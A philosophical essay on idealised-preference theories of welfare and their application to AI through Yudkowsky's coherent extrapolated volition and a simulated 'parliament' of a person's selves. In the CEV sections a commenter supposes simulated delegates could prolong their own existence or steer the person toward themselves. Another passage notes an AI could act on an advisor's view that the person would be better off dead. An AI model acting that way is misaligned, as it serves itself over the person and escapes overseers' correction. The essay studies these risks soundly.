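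Enoch had claimed that anyone who connects a person's good with their desires should start from actual desires, because the good has to suit the actual person rather than their idealised advisor. Sobel answered with everyday cases, such as parents telling children to try something because they might like it, or travellers asking locals which restaurants are good. A traveller would be very odd to refuse to ask because the desires they would form after hearing the answer were alien to them. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch returned to the point that philosophers who explain value by our responses rarely let all of our actual responses count.

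Sobel admitted that grounding value in desire is more contentious outside matters of taste. He said this didn't affect his reply, because Enoch's charge was that the grounding view fails on its own terms. The reply does extend beyond ice cream to anything that people can picture wrongly, including marriages and careers. But it justifies only as much information as an accurate picture requires. Someone deciding whether to become a dentist needs to know what the days are like, but not the date of every battle in the Thirty Years War. Sobel also accepted that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate picture, and he had argued that no advisor could picture every life accurately. Someone who has kissed many people, for instance, can no longer find out what another of those kisses would have been like as a first kiss. The reply is therefore more convincing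 about choices between a few options than about choices between whole lives.

It also gives no reason to make a person's preferences consistent. Fred has an accurate picture of all three lunches, so by Sobel's test none of his preferences is defective. A theorist who wants Fred's informed self to have transitive preferences must defend that requirement separately.

### Settling for a less perfect advisor

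One response to these difficulties is to require less idealisation. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguished informed preferences from ideal ones. Informed preferences are those people can form with accurate information and considered judgement, whereas ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli thought that the critics had cast doubt on theories based on ideal preferences, but that theories based on informed preferences survive their criticisms.

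The distinction helps with the question of authority. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that a self with radically different brain capacities is a different individual and so can't judge Cowen's welfare. Mario Rizzo, another economist, wrote in 2025 that satisfying counterfactual preferences is only tenuously connected to the welfare of the actual person. These objections have some force against an advisor who knows everything, but not against one who differs from the actual person only in having read a lease before signing it. Elson, in *David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, made a related point about Bernard Williams's view that people have reason to do only what sound deliberation from their existing motives could move them to do. Elson noted that correcting someone's false beliefs requires much less than giving them every true one, and he thought that a version of Williams's view that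 required only the correction of false beliefs would avoid some of Sobel's criticisms.

But less demanding conditions leave more to settle. Fumagalli accepted that how much someone must know to count as informed may vary with the person and the choice, and Elson observed that deliberation can often follow many sound routes from the same starting point. If one route could lead Susan to the convent and another to the jazz club, the weaker conditions make her advisor more believable but no better able to settle which she should choose.

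The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues had a different complaint. They thought that economists who reconstruct people's informed preferences imagine a consistent agent hidden inside each inconsistent person, and that psychology gives no support for this. Fumagalli replied that economists can say which preferences count without supposing that any such agent exists. His example was a rule by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel:

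*One option is unambiguously better for a person than another if they never choose the second when the first is available.*

The rule leaves it indeterminate which option is better for someone if their choices vary with details that don't affect their welfare and they have made no demonstrable mistake. To apply it to Fred, we would also need to know what he orders from the full menu. Suppose he orders pizza. Spaghetti is then no longer unambiguously better than pizza, because he has chosen pizza when spaghetti was available, even though he still prefers spaghetti when those are the only two dishes. This removes the cycle, but only by letting his choice from three dishes override one of his choices from two.

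Fumagalli defended the conditions themselves by arguing that people tend to do better when they satisfy informed and consistent preferences than when they satisfy ill-informed or inconsistent ones. Enoch's watch example applies here too, because if welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, there is no separate measure of welfare by which to call those preferences reliable. Fumagalli is more convincing when he notes that intransitive preferences expose people to sure losses. Someone who pays a little for each swap around a cycle ends up with what they started with and less money, which they can recognise as a loss by their own standards.

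The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson avoid the problem by treating preferences only as evidence. If people seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them, their preferences indicate what is good for them, whatever the right theory of welfare is. Enoch's watch doesn't count against this view, because the preferences are supposed to track what is good for people. Fumagalli objected that without a theory of welfare it is hard to tell whether someone is a good judge of it. He has a point about difficult cases, but we hardly need a theory to see that the person reaching for the bleach is judging badly.

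### No ideal self at all

Eden Lin argued in 2019 that people who ground well-being in a person's attitudes don't need to idealise at all. The usual reason for idealising is that people want things that would make them miserable and fail to want things they would love. Lin proposed looking instead at the attitudes a person would have if they got the thing. If Sobel ate pineapple, he would like it, so eating it would be good for him. A woman might want to marry her sweetheart but, once married, want to be out of the marriage. We can take this into account by considering what she would want as his wife, without imagining her any wiser than marriage would make her.

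Other philosophers rely on people's actual desires but count only some of them. Donald Hubin counted only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. If someone gets what they thought they wanted and is disappointed, that is a sign that they never intrinsically desired it. Enoch replied that selecting among actual desires needs a justification as much as idealising does. Lin can offer one, since it seems reasonable that the attitudes of the person who receives something should decide whether it benefits them.

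This gives up some of the protection that idealisation offered. Someone may sink into idle contentment and never regret having lost the desire for anything better. Judged by the attitudes they have in that life, it is going well. Lin's proposal also has trouble with Fred's choice of lunch. If he eats the pizza, he would rather have had the spaghetti. If he eats the spaghetti, he would rather have had the saltimbocca, and if he eats the saltimbocca, he wishes he had saved his money and ordered the pizza. We can learn from his attitudes in each situation how each lunch disappoints him, but not which is best, unless we can also measure how strong each disappointment would be.

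### The person's own standards

Dorsey thought critics and defenders of idealisation had both overlooked how different its roles can be. On his view, anyone who grounds a person's good in that person's attitudes is committed to idealising those attitudes, though not in the usual way, which is to add facts and experiences. The natural alternative is to appeal to standards the person already accepts. Suppose a man thinks envy is a bad reason for wanting anything, then realises he wants a boat only because his brother has one. If we disregard his desire for the boat, we are holding him to his own standard. He can't complain that it is alien to him, and we haven't assumed that boats are worthless. Rosati moved in this direction in 1996, when she proposed looking to the desires people would have under conditions they themselves find authoritative.

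This might justify the demand for consistency that Sobel's rationale does not support. The cycle violates Fred's own standard if he thinks his preferences ought to be transitive, but not if he has read Baumann and thinks there is nothing wrong with the cycle.

But people's standards can conflict as much as their other attitudes do. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, compares telling someone to resolve such a conflict by their best procedure to telling a group divided over voting methods to vote by the best method. He also asks why attitudes about attitudes should have priority. His character Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail, and she wishes she didn't. We side with the wish, but it is also a desire, and the claim that such wishes should always take priority over the desires they are about needs an argument.

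Using the standards that the person would have after idealisation doesn't solve the problem, because those standards depend on which idealisation we choose. We can't settle that choice by asking whether people would approve of a procedure once they had been through it, because too many procedures would pass. Carlsmith points out that if he could brainwash you into wanting nothing but paperclips, he could probably do it in a way that made you think you had discovered what really matters. It is also unclear when a procedure has been checked enough for mistakes. Even if ten copies of a person spent a thousand years on each step of the reasoning, one could still ask why not use a hundred copies and a billion years.

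### When the procedures disagree

Carlsmith explains why the choice of idealisation procedure matters so much by imagining Clippy, a robot with the instruction to maximise paperclips written in a particular place in its software. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent without changing the instruction, and anyone could find out what Clippy values by reading it, without consulting an ideal Clippy. People's values aren't written down anywhere we could check. If their values simply are whatever the idealisation produces, we can't fault a procedure for having changed them.

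He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on him. A fully informed version of him would presumably have read it. Before reading it, he considers it brainwashing, but afterwards he would consider it insight. Sobel's rationale doesn't clearly help, since there may be nothing that either version of him pictures inaccurately. Ruling out persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, as a hypnotic pattern might, doesn't exclude the novel, which works because of its content. That rule would also count against people's attachment to their home town, since they would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there.

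Another of Carlsmith's characters, Francene, prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she keeps paying to trade one holiday for the next. He supposes that if she reflected on her losses, she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third. Perhaps she would, but like Fred, she could stop losing money just as well by giving up any one of her three preferences. More information about the cities might not settle which one to give up either. Carlsmith makes the general point that if imperfect knowledge of the world can't determine what to want for its own sake, perfect knowledge can't either.

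Carlsmith considers two responses to this. The different procedures might produce similar results, which nobody can rule out. Or we could tolerate a good deal of disagreement among a person's idealised selves and rely on what they mostly share. Few if any of Carlsmith's plausible idealised selves want to devote their lives to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. This handles eccentric selves better than requiring all of a person's informed selves to agree, because one possible Carlsmith who wanted to eat bricks wouldn't change the verdict. But if the majority decides, the combined preferences can again form a cycle, even if each idealised self has a consistent ranking.

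When a person's idealised selves still disagree, Carlsmith thinks the actual person has to choose which to heed. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that compute something the real Carlsmith can't understand. The real Carlsmith would be inclined to create a world of happy puppies, which his counterpart calls a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith doubts that any further fact settles their disagreement. He also describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it.

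This is a comforting answer to the friend, but it weakens ideal advisor theories. Much of their appeal was that they allow people to be wrong about their own good, and someone who is free to dismiss any advisor they dislike can always avoid being wrong. Carlsmith accepts that such a choice would be in a sense infallible, and admits he has no worked-out account of how it differs from picking arbitrarily. The problem is smaller when the person has already settled what they want. Someone who wants water and not poison is mistaken to choose the glass of bleach, whichever advisor they trust.

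One reader of the essay suggested that people could idealise themselves in small steps. They would start with a version of themselves they already trust more than their present self, such as one with more time and fewer emergencies, and let that version choose the next improvement. Carlsmith thought this reasonable. The reader warned that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, and that the method soon stops being useful once the obvious problems are fixed. It might get Francene to stop paying for tickets while she thinks, but one of her selves would eventually have to decide which preference to give up.

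## Coherent extrapolated volition and the 2013 MIRI analysis

Someone who idealises themselves in small steps can stop if they dislike where the steps are leading, but an AI that acts on a prediction of what they would want after many such steps needs a procedure specified in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), proposed one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was looking for a goal that programmers could safely give to an AI much more capable than they were. He didn't want them to write a list of moral principles, because they might get the principles wrong and be unable to correct them. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the AI would instead work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

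### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky's simplest case is a man choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses that it is in box A, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, the man's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. Handing him box A wouldn't help him, and there are several possible explanations why. He would be disappointed when he opened it, he would later wish he had chosen the other one, he wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he would have asked for B if he had known. These explanations all favour box B, but they can have different implications in other cases. For example, someone who sinks into idle contentment is never disappointed and never wishes he had chosen otherwise, although he might have chosen otherwise if he had known how he would end up.

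The proposal idealises a single person in three ways, which Arbital later described as knowing what the AI knows, considering all the arguments, and knowing oneself perfectly. The man with the boxes only needs more knowledge. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks needs more thought, because after another week of thinking they would find a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer it.

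Self-knowledge matters most when people are wrong about their own motives. Yudkowsky imagines a man who has decided to kill someone called Steve, and who says it's because Steve hurts people. In fact, the man hates Steve and made up that reason. He also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes one day to be free of it. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of the man's volition.

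This verdict depends on which part of the man we change. If we weakened his disapproval of hatred and left the hatred alone, he might kill Steve without regret. Yudkowsky can answer that the man wants to lose the hatred and keep the disapproval, so he would welcome only one of these changes. That is a reasonable answer for this man, but it assumes that his wishes about his desires take priority over the desires themselves, and it doesn't answer Carlsmith's question about why they should.

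Yudkowsky also saw a risk of circularity. We can't find out what "wiser" means by asking a wiser version of someone, because we would need to know what "wiser" means to identify that version. So the extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self". We can ask how the person would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, use that definition to extrapolate further, and then ask again.

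### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky did not assume that this procedure would give one clear answer, even for one person. He suggested three measures of how far short it might fall:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the person's volition is. For example, there might be a 30% chance that they will want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is how far their volition contradicts itself. They might not want a banana if they got one, but complain indignantly if they didn't.
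- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain their volition to them as they are now.

Someone who ranks the same three careers differently from week to week has a lot of spread, though each week's ranking may be consistent. Fred's preferences about lunch are muddled because, whichever dish he orders, he would rather have had something else.

To illustrate distance, Yudkowsky imagines asking a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI how to program one. The man would need years of education before he could answer, and his different possible future selves would write different programs. He might not recognise any of these selves. But his present wishes already rule out some outcomes, such as a machine covering the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

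This is why Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat warnings differently from recommendations. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. He proposed this as a rule about humanity's wishes, and soon came to doubt that it belonged in the AI's starting procedure. The rule also makes sense as advice to one person. If most of Susan's possible future selves would regret a choice, she has reason to hesitate, even if they disagree about what she should do instead.

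The rule handles spread better than muddle, because an advisor that looks mainly for objections will find one to every lunch Fred could order. If spread and muddle were too great, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the problem pending, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He accepted that there might be nothing that humanity wants in the relevant sense, and thought it would be a serious mistake to force an answer. An AI that treated Fred's preferences the same way would presumably let him choose his own lunch.

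### From one person to everyone

Although CEV was a proposal about humanity, one variant of it would still face the problems that arise in idealising one person. Tarleton (2010) described this variant in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a report with the same main title as Yudkowsky's. An AI would first extrapolate each individual's preferences by correcting their factual mistakes and letting them reflect. The extrapolated people would then negotiate a single utility function for the AI to act on.

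Suppose Susan takes part in such a negotiation, and her extrapolation has produced one self who wants the convent and another who wants to sing jazz. Somebody has to decide whether to send one of them, both with a full vote each, or both with half a vote each. If Fred takes part, the others could extract a small concession from him for each swap around his circle of preferences. The negotiators therefore need a way to settle what each person wants before they begin.

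Yudkowsky had rejected individual volition as a starting point, though he thought humanity could end up there. He argued that programmers who started with separate individuals would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals' wishes interact, whereas people could always use a collective procedure to choose an individual one. He also thought that people develop by dealing with one another, so an AI shouldn't extrapolate a person as if they had made every decision "alone in a padded cell". Infants were another difficulty, since a six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult.

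He thought that a population might be easier to predict than a person. From an approximate extrapolation, we might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposal, while being much less sure about any one person. Pollsters do something similar when they forecast an election. But such a forecast still assumes that there is usually a fact about whether a given person would agree, and there is no such fact if the answer depends on which of their possible selves we ask. Muehlhauser and crazy88 claimed only that working out humanity's volition might require at least partly working out the volitions of individuals, and that seems right.

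### Defining a person's good and estimating it

Muehlhauser and Helm had already recommended ideal preference theories as a promising approach to machine ethics, on the ground that human values are complex and hard to specify. In 2013 Muehlhauser and crazy88 considered whether the philosophical objections to such theories would also defeat personal CEV, meaning the extrapolated volition of one individual. (MIRI later published a citable version of their article under the names Muehlhauser and Williamson.)

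"Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" first distinguishes the two by their purpose. Ideal advisor theorists usually try to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so their theories have to give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case. Personal CEV is a method an AI could use to find out what is good for a person, so it only has to be reasonably accurate.

The comparison with bathroom scales also shows a gap in this defence, because scales measure weight, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 do not say what personal CEV is supposed to estimate. If a person's good is independent of their preferences, extrapolated preferences can be imperfect evidence of it, and a little disagreement among them does no great harm. If a person's good consists in what their informed self would want, the AI is estimating the outcome of a perfect extrapolation. In that case, there is nothing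 to estimate if a perfect extrapolation would have no single outcome.

It is unclear which of these Yudkowsky had in mind in 2004. He wrote that all he could do was take the reply he would give if he knew more and had grown up further, "and call it the right answer", which sounds like the grounding view. But he also wrote that CEV has no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. The two remarks are compatible if his perfectly extrapolated reply is the right answer and the AI's output is only a prediction of it. On that reading, the distinction between defining and estimating accounts for the AI's errors but doesn't resolve disagreements among the person's idealised selves.

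A commenter on the 2013 article thought Muehlhauser and crazy88 had the demand for precision backwards. An AI needs an unambiguous answer, at least for some purposes, because it has to act. But the commenter argued that a theory should be no more precise than its subject, so a theory that gave the exact number of grains needed to make a heap would be suspect, as would an exact definition of baldness. The commenter would have been a little surprised, but not shocked, to learn that there is an exact ranking of what is best for them.

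This seems a good defence of ideal advisor theories that leave some pairs of lives unranked, but it doesn't extend to cycles. A theory of heaps can leave open whether forty grains are a heap, but it shouldn't imply that one pile is more of a heap than a second, the second more than a third, and the third more than the first. So a theorist who accepts that a person's good is vague still has to explain Fred's case.

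### Sobel's objections applied to an AI

Muehlhauser and crazy88 went through Sobel's four objections and found that each seems to apply to personal CEV. They noted that CEV, like some ideal advisor theories, extrapolates the person instead of specifying a perfected self.

An AI that extrapolates Susan at twenty and at fifty may get conflicting results, which is the problem of too many voices. Muehlhauser and crazy88 considered three solutions and found a difficulty with each. Choosing the self at one particular time looks arbitrary. Combining the selves requires a way to weigh their wishes against each other. The claim that all the selves would agree needs an argument, and nobody has given one.

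Two of Sobel's objections concern the amnesia model, in which an advisor forgets each life before living the next and later recovers the memories. Recovering them might mislead the advisor or drive it mad. If Sobel's reasons for turning to this model are sound, an AI seems to need simulated people who forget their lives in this way. It could use only advisors who stay sane, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 suspected that anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them might go mad.

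Sobel's other objection was that an advisor accustomed to perfection may think its actual self would be better off dead. This is more alarming in an AI than in a philosophical theory, because a theorist can reject a theory that leads to that conclusion, while an AI might act on the advice.

### A parliament of one person's selves

To show that much depends on how an AI extrapolates, Muehlhauser and crazy88 described a procedure based on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had put forward in 2009. It would work as follows:

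1. The AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in their life and along different paths.
2. It appoints some of these versions to a parliament.
3. The delegates vote on the choices that the person faces, and trade with one another.
4. The AI takes the outcome as the person's extrapolated volition.

They claimed that this procedure avoids at least three of the four objections, all except the one about being better off dead. It combines the many voices by voting and trading, and it doesn't use amnesia, so objections to the amnesia model don't apply. They also said they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew what their parliaments had decided.

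The answer to the problem of too many voices is incomplete, because Muehlhauser and crazy88 do not say how the delegates are to vote. If they vote on two options at a time, three consistent delegates can produce a cycle, and then the order of the votes decides the result. If they score the options instead, we need to know how to compare their scores. Suppose two versions of Susan score her options like this:

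| | Jazz | Convent |
|---|---|---|
| Susan extrapolated from twenty | 90 | 40 |
| Susan extrapolated from fifty | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 100 |

Jazz wins, but doubling the older Susan's scores to 40 and 120 makes the convent win by 160 to 130, even though her preferences are unchanged. In a note, Muehlhauser and crazy88 call this difficulty an intrapersonal version of the standard worry about comparing different people's well-being. One commenter asked why a parliament should be an acceptable solution within one person when nobody accepts it as a final solution between people.

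Trading helps in some cases. Suppose the younger Susan wants to sing and live in the city, the older Susan wants to teach and live in the country, and the younger one cares more about the work while the older one cares more about the place. Without needing a common scale, they could agree on singing in the country, which each prefers to teaching in the city. They have less to trade if the only question is whether to enter a convent. Even when a trade is possible, its terms depend on what happens if the delegates can't agree. The AI might then pick a delegate at random to decide, or leave the actual Susan as she is, and the delegates' bargaining positions depend on which fallback it uses.

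Yudkowsky was less worried about this in the comments on the article. He pointed out that his original proposal already involved a range of possible volitions, and said that Bostrom's parliament was the best model yet offered for combining them. In his view, the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model. This is a good answer to the worry that there are too many voices, but Sobel's worry was that they disagree. With better hardware, an AI might find that 5,200 of Susan's 10,000 possible selves favour the convent. It would still need a reason to think that this makes the convent better for her, and it would get a different figure if it sampled her possible lives differently.

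### Delegates who have lived one life

The parliament avoids the problems of amnesia because no delegate lives more than one life. But Sobel introduced amnesia so that somebody could compare the lives from experience, and in the parliament nobody can, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 admitted. If some lives can only be judged by living them, every delegate may overrate or underrate parts of their own life because they don't know what the alternatives are like. Muehlhauser and crazy88 thought the parliament might therefore fail as a definition of personal good, but that it might still be adequate for an AI if the delegates' combined knowledge was good enough.

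Whether the parliament is good enough depends on what kind of mistakes its delegates make. People tend to acquire values that suit the life they lead, so a banker and a monk will probably each undervalue the other's life. Random errors would mostly cancel out in a large parliament, but these errors favour whichever kind of life has the most delegates, and the AI chooses the delegates. The parliament is more reliable at judging lives that are bad by almost anyone's standards, since the monk and the banker can both tell that they wouldn't want constant pain.

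The parliament handles the original objection about madness better, because no delegate has to remember millions of years of other lives. But Muehlhauser and crazy88 worried that if most of the lives a person could live would drive them insane, a parliament chosen at random might hold "a vote by the mad". If 60% of the possible lives did this, a random parliament of 101 would have a mad majority about 98% of the time. The AI would have to exclude the mad delegates without excluding the merely eccentric. It could perhaps test delegates' memory and reasoning and ignore what they want, but a delegate could pass both tests and still have a very strange idea of a good life.

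Even sane delegates might not serve the person they came from. A commenter suggested that they might keep debating to prolong their own existence, or recommend whatever life would make the person most like themselves. Shemmer's convert, who wanted his actual self to follow him into the church, resembles the second kind of delegate. Delegates might also decide that the person isn't really them and choose the most amusing life for that person. The AI can't appoint delegates who want what is good for the person, because it is holding the parliament to find out what that is.

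Another commenter proposed fixing the standard beforehand, so that the delegates couldn't change it midway. The person could choose a weighted average of factors such as long life, happiness and influence, have the AI score each simulated life, and pick an acceptable one from the top ten. Someone else replied that a person who already has a well-defined utility function doesn't need the parliament.

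### Whether simulated selves are people

If the simulations are accurate enough, the delegates may be people with moral standing, and the AI would be responsible for what happens to them. Muehlhauser and crazy88 raised this as an open problem. A commenter quoted a passage from Iain Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* in which most civilisations think it wrong to create detailed simulated populations and then switch them off. The AI would face a similar problem whenever a parliament finished its work.

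Yudkowsky had considered the danger in 2004. He thought we can predict what people will do, at least roughly, without creating new people in our heads, and that an AI might be able to do the same. But he accepted that a ban on conscious simulations might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, bias the results, or even prevent the extrapolation from starting. For example, the AI might be unable to extrapolate what people would decide counts as a conscious simulation.

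The ban is especially awkward if Sobel is right that some lives can only be judged from experience. A delegate who has experienced life in a convent is presumably conscious, and an unconscious model of that delegate hasn't experienced anything. The AI would therefore have to create people or do without the experience that the delegates were supposed to supply. It could avoid this dilemma if an accurate model of how a nun would describe and rate her life were enough. One commenter expected a real AI to use approximations of this kind instead of a crowd of enhanced copies, and thought that Sobel's arguments might then not apply, since they are about what happens to human-like advisors. That may be true of his arguments about madness and amnesia, but an approximation of two selves who disagree would still have to include their disagreement.

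### Getting a utility function out of a person

In his comments on the article, Yudkowsky said he wanted a description of what is good for people that an AI could approximate. He compared this to programming a computer to play chess. The programmer needs to give the computer a test it can run to tell whether a position is won, because telling it to make good moves, or that good moves are wise and well informed, is useless. With that test, a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, and a real computer can approximate that search.

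The method is fairly simple in the case of the glass of bleach. An AI that models the thirsty person accurately will predict that they drink from the glass. If it can separate the person's ultimate desires from their beliefs, it can replace those beliefs with its own, run the model again, and predict that they would choose water.

Yudkowsky thought most of the difficulty would lie in the separation. In 2004 he had written that "human psychology doesn't run on utility functions" and that it contains hundreds of different drives. In 2013 he said that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function, but that neither idealisation nor extrapolation, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 defined them, seemed enough to extract one from an accurate model of a person. An AI can give the model unlimited knowledge, or make a few changes and predict what it will be like in twenty years, but the model may still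 have conflicting drives.

Yudkowsky used this point to answer the objection that an advisor might think its actual self would be better off dead. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Yudkowsky said that experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences. Just to make people's preferences consistent, an AI would therefore have to replace their judgements about gains and losses with judgements about the outcomes themselves, and he thought this would also remove the wish for death.

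We can check this with invented numbers. Suppose a year of the advisor's life is worth 100, a year of the actual person's life is worth 40, and a year of being dead is worth 0. The advisor might see each year of the person's life as a loss of 60, which feels like −120 if losses count double. If it regards death as neutral, because nobody is there to feel the loss, death looks better. Judged by outcomes, the person's life is better, since it is worth 40 a year and death is worth nothing, so Yudkowsky's reply works in this case. But the advisor's mistake was comparing only one of the two options with its own life, not counting losses double. If it had also counted death as a loss from its own position, death would have scored −200, and it would have preferred the person's life even with the doubling.

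Yudkowsky would also give the repaired advisor an accurate model of the actual person, so that it doesn't assume the person experiences things as it does. The advisor would know that losing a job hurts someone who hates losses, and that a modest improvement might delight them.

Removing judgements about gains and losses can leave more than one way to rank the outcomes. Suppose someone is choosing between a job with higher pay and a job with longer holidays. As a gain, the extra pay is worth 10 to them and the extra holiday is worth 9. As a loss, the pay counts for 2 times as much and the holiday for 2.5 times as much:

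| | Extra pay | Extra holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Value as a gain | 10 | 9 |
| Value as a loss | 20 | 22.5 |

The person prefers whichever job they already have. Leaving the well-paid job would mean losing 20 to gain 9, and leaving the job with longer holidays would mean losing 22.5 to gain 10. If the AI uses the values of gains, the well-paid job is better for them, and if it uses the values of losses, the job with longer holidays is better. Both methods yield consistent preferences, and the person's psychology doesn't determine which to use.

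Another commenter said that an advisor whose own life was so much better would have no reason to recommend death, because it could recommend raising the person to its own level. The process that produced the advisor must already exist, so the AI could repeat it on the actual person. But predicting what someone would be like with far greater abilities is much easier than giving them those abilities, and the advisor would still have to judge the ordinary lives of people who could not be raised to its level or who refused.

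### The addict's preference

Yudkowsky thought that an advisor with a consistent utility function wouldn't need amnesia, since it could survey a model of each possible life without living any of them. He also doubted that the best judge of a life is always the person who has lived it. For example, if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea. He wanted his advisor to know this, but not to treat it as a reason to give him heroin.

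He therefore wanted the advisor to judge future experiences by the person's current values, including the value they now place on satisfying desires they don't have yet. Someone who has never tasted pineapple can still like the idea of discovering a food they enjoy, so the advisor can recommend pineapple. Most people don't like the idea of acquiring a craving that takes over their life, so the advisor won't recommend heroin to them. Lin's proposal relies on the attitudes people would have once they got the thing, so it gives a worse answer about heroin, at least if the addict goes on wanting the drug for its own sake.

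Yudkowsky admitted that his answer replaces Sobel's problem with that of designing an advisor that cares about a person's future selves without simply adopting their desires. He also had no good idea how an advisor could value conscious experiences without being conscious itself, which he compared to modelling how things get wet without modelling any water. His rule works best when a person's current values clearly favour or oppose the change, as they usually do with heroin. If Susan has no settled view on whether it would be good to become someone who loves convent life, her current values give the advisor little guidance.

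## Experiences that change a person's values, from 2014

Susan has no settled view on whether it would be good to become someone who loves convent life. Many people are in a similar position when they wonder whether to have a child. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that such choices are a problem for anyone who wants to choose rationally, because people can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like, and becoming one changes what they want.

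### What a person can't know beforehand

Paul distinguished two ways in which an experience can change someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches them something they could not have learned without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a fruit. Someone who has never tasted it may have heard that it smells like dead rats and that people either love it or despise it, but they won't know what it tastes like or how they will react until they take a bite.

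An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences and values. Eating durian is unlikely to do that, but having a child often does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes parenthood as Paul's paradigm case. Her argument about it goes roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person must estimate how much they would value life with a child and life without one.
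2. Nobody can know what being a parent will be like for them until they are one.
3. So they can't make the estimate before they choose.
4. Even if they could, having the child would change their values, and they would have to decide whether to use their present values or their future ones.

At the third step, as Villiger (2024) puts it, rational decision-making "runs into a dead end".

This argument strengthens Sobel's claim that only someone who has lived certain lives can judge them. The choice of whether to have children is common, so an ideal advisor theorist can't treat such lives as rare exceptions. They might have said that about entering a convent, which few people seriously consider. The problem also remains if the advisor doesn't have to rank every possible life, because this choice involves only two.

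Tiberius (2005), in *Wisdom and Perspective*, had already argued that people can learn some of what is valuable only by being absorbed in it. One of her examples is a reserved businessman in Ann Patchett's novel *Bel Canto*, who discovers romantic love while gunmen are holding him hostage. He could not have discovered it by reflecting, because he didn't know that love was missing from his life. Tiberius also thought that nobody can be absorbed in everything at once. A rock climber who plans her garden and wonders about the meaning of life while she climbs will miss much of what climbing has to offer.

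But Tiberius was not pessimistic about comparing these things afterwards. She thought people move in and out of absorption, and that what they learn while absorbed informs their later reflection. When his children are asleep, a father can think about how much they matter to him, drawing on memories that a childless person doesn't have.

### Asking people who have done it

The main reply to Paul is that a person can learn from others' reports and from statistics. Suppose that 70% of people with tastes like yours love durian and the rest despise it. If loving it is worth 10 to you and despising it is worth −5, you can work out, without knowing how durian tastes, that trying it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5.

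Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, used similar evidence about parenthood. He had been wondering for over a decade whether to adopt a child. After becoming parents, some of his friends had come to value time with their child above time with their friends, and he concluded that the same might happen to him. His theory lets people be uncertain about their future values in the same way they are uncertain about the weather.

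Paul held that testimony is not enough, because it doesn't tell you how you will value the experience. That is true, but it only leaves you uncertain, and people can choose rationally under uncertainty. So the reply seems to work against the third step, at least where enough similar people have had the experience. Parents are also better witnesses than the monk and the banker, since every parent has also lived without children.

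The reply doesn't work against the fourth step. If most parents are glad they had children, they are judging by the values that having children gave them. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without forcing them. Richard Thaler and Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people approve of it by their own standards. But Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that someone whom a government nudges into a transformative experience may approve afterwards only because the experience changed their values.

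Pettigrew's book describes two cases in which a person's later attitude is a poor guide. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and won't wish she had waited. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book a failure and wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. As in Bykvist's example of marriage, she will prefer whichever option she didn't choose.

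### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to reach a decision. Each self assigns utilities to the options, and each has a weight. The weights can't be negative and they add up to 1. The value of an option x to the whole person is then

U(x) = α₁U₁(x) + α₂U₂(x) + … + αₙUₙ(x),

where U₁ is the first self's utility function and α₁ is its weight. If the outcome is uncertain, the person uses their present beliefs to work out the expected value.

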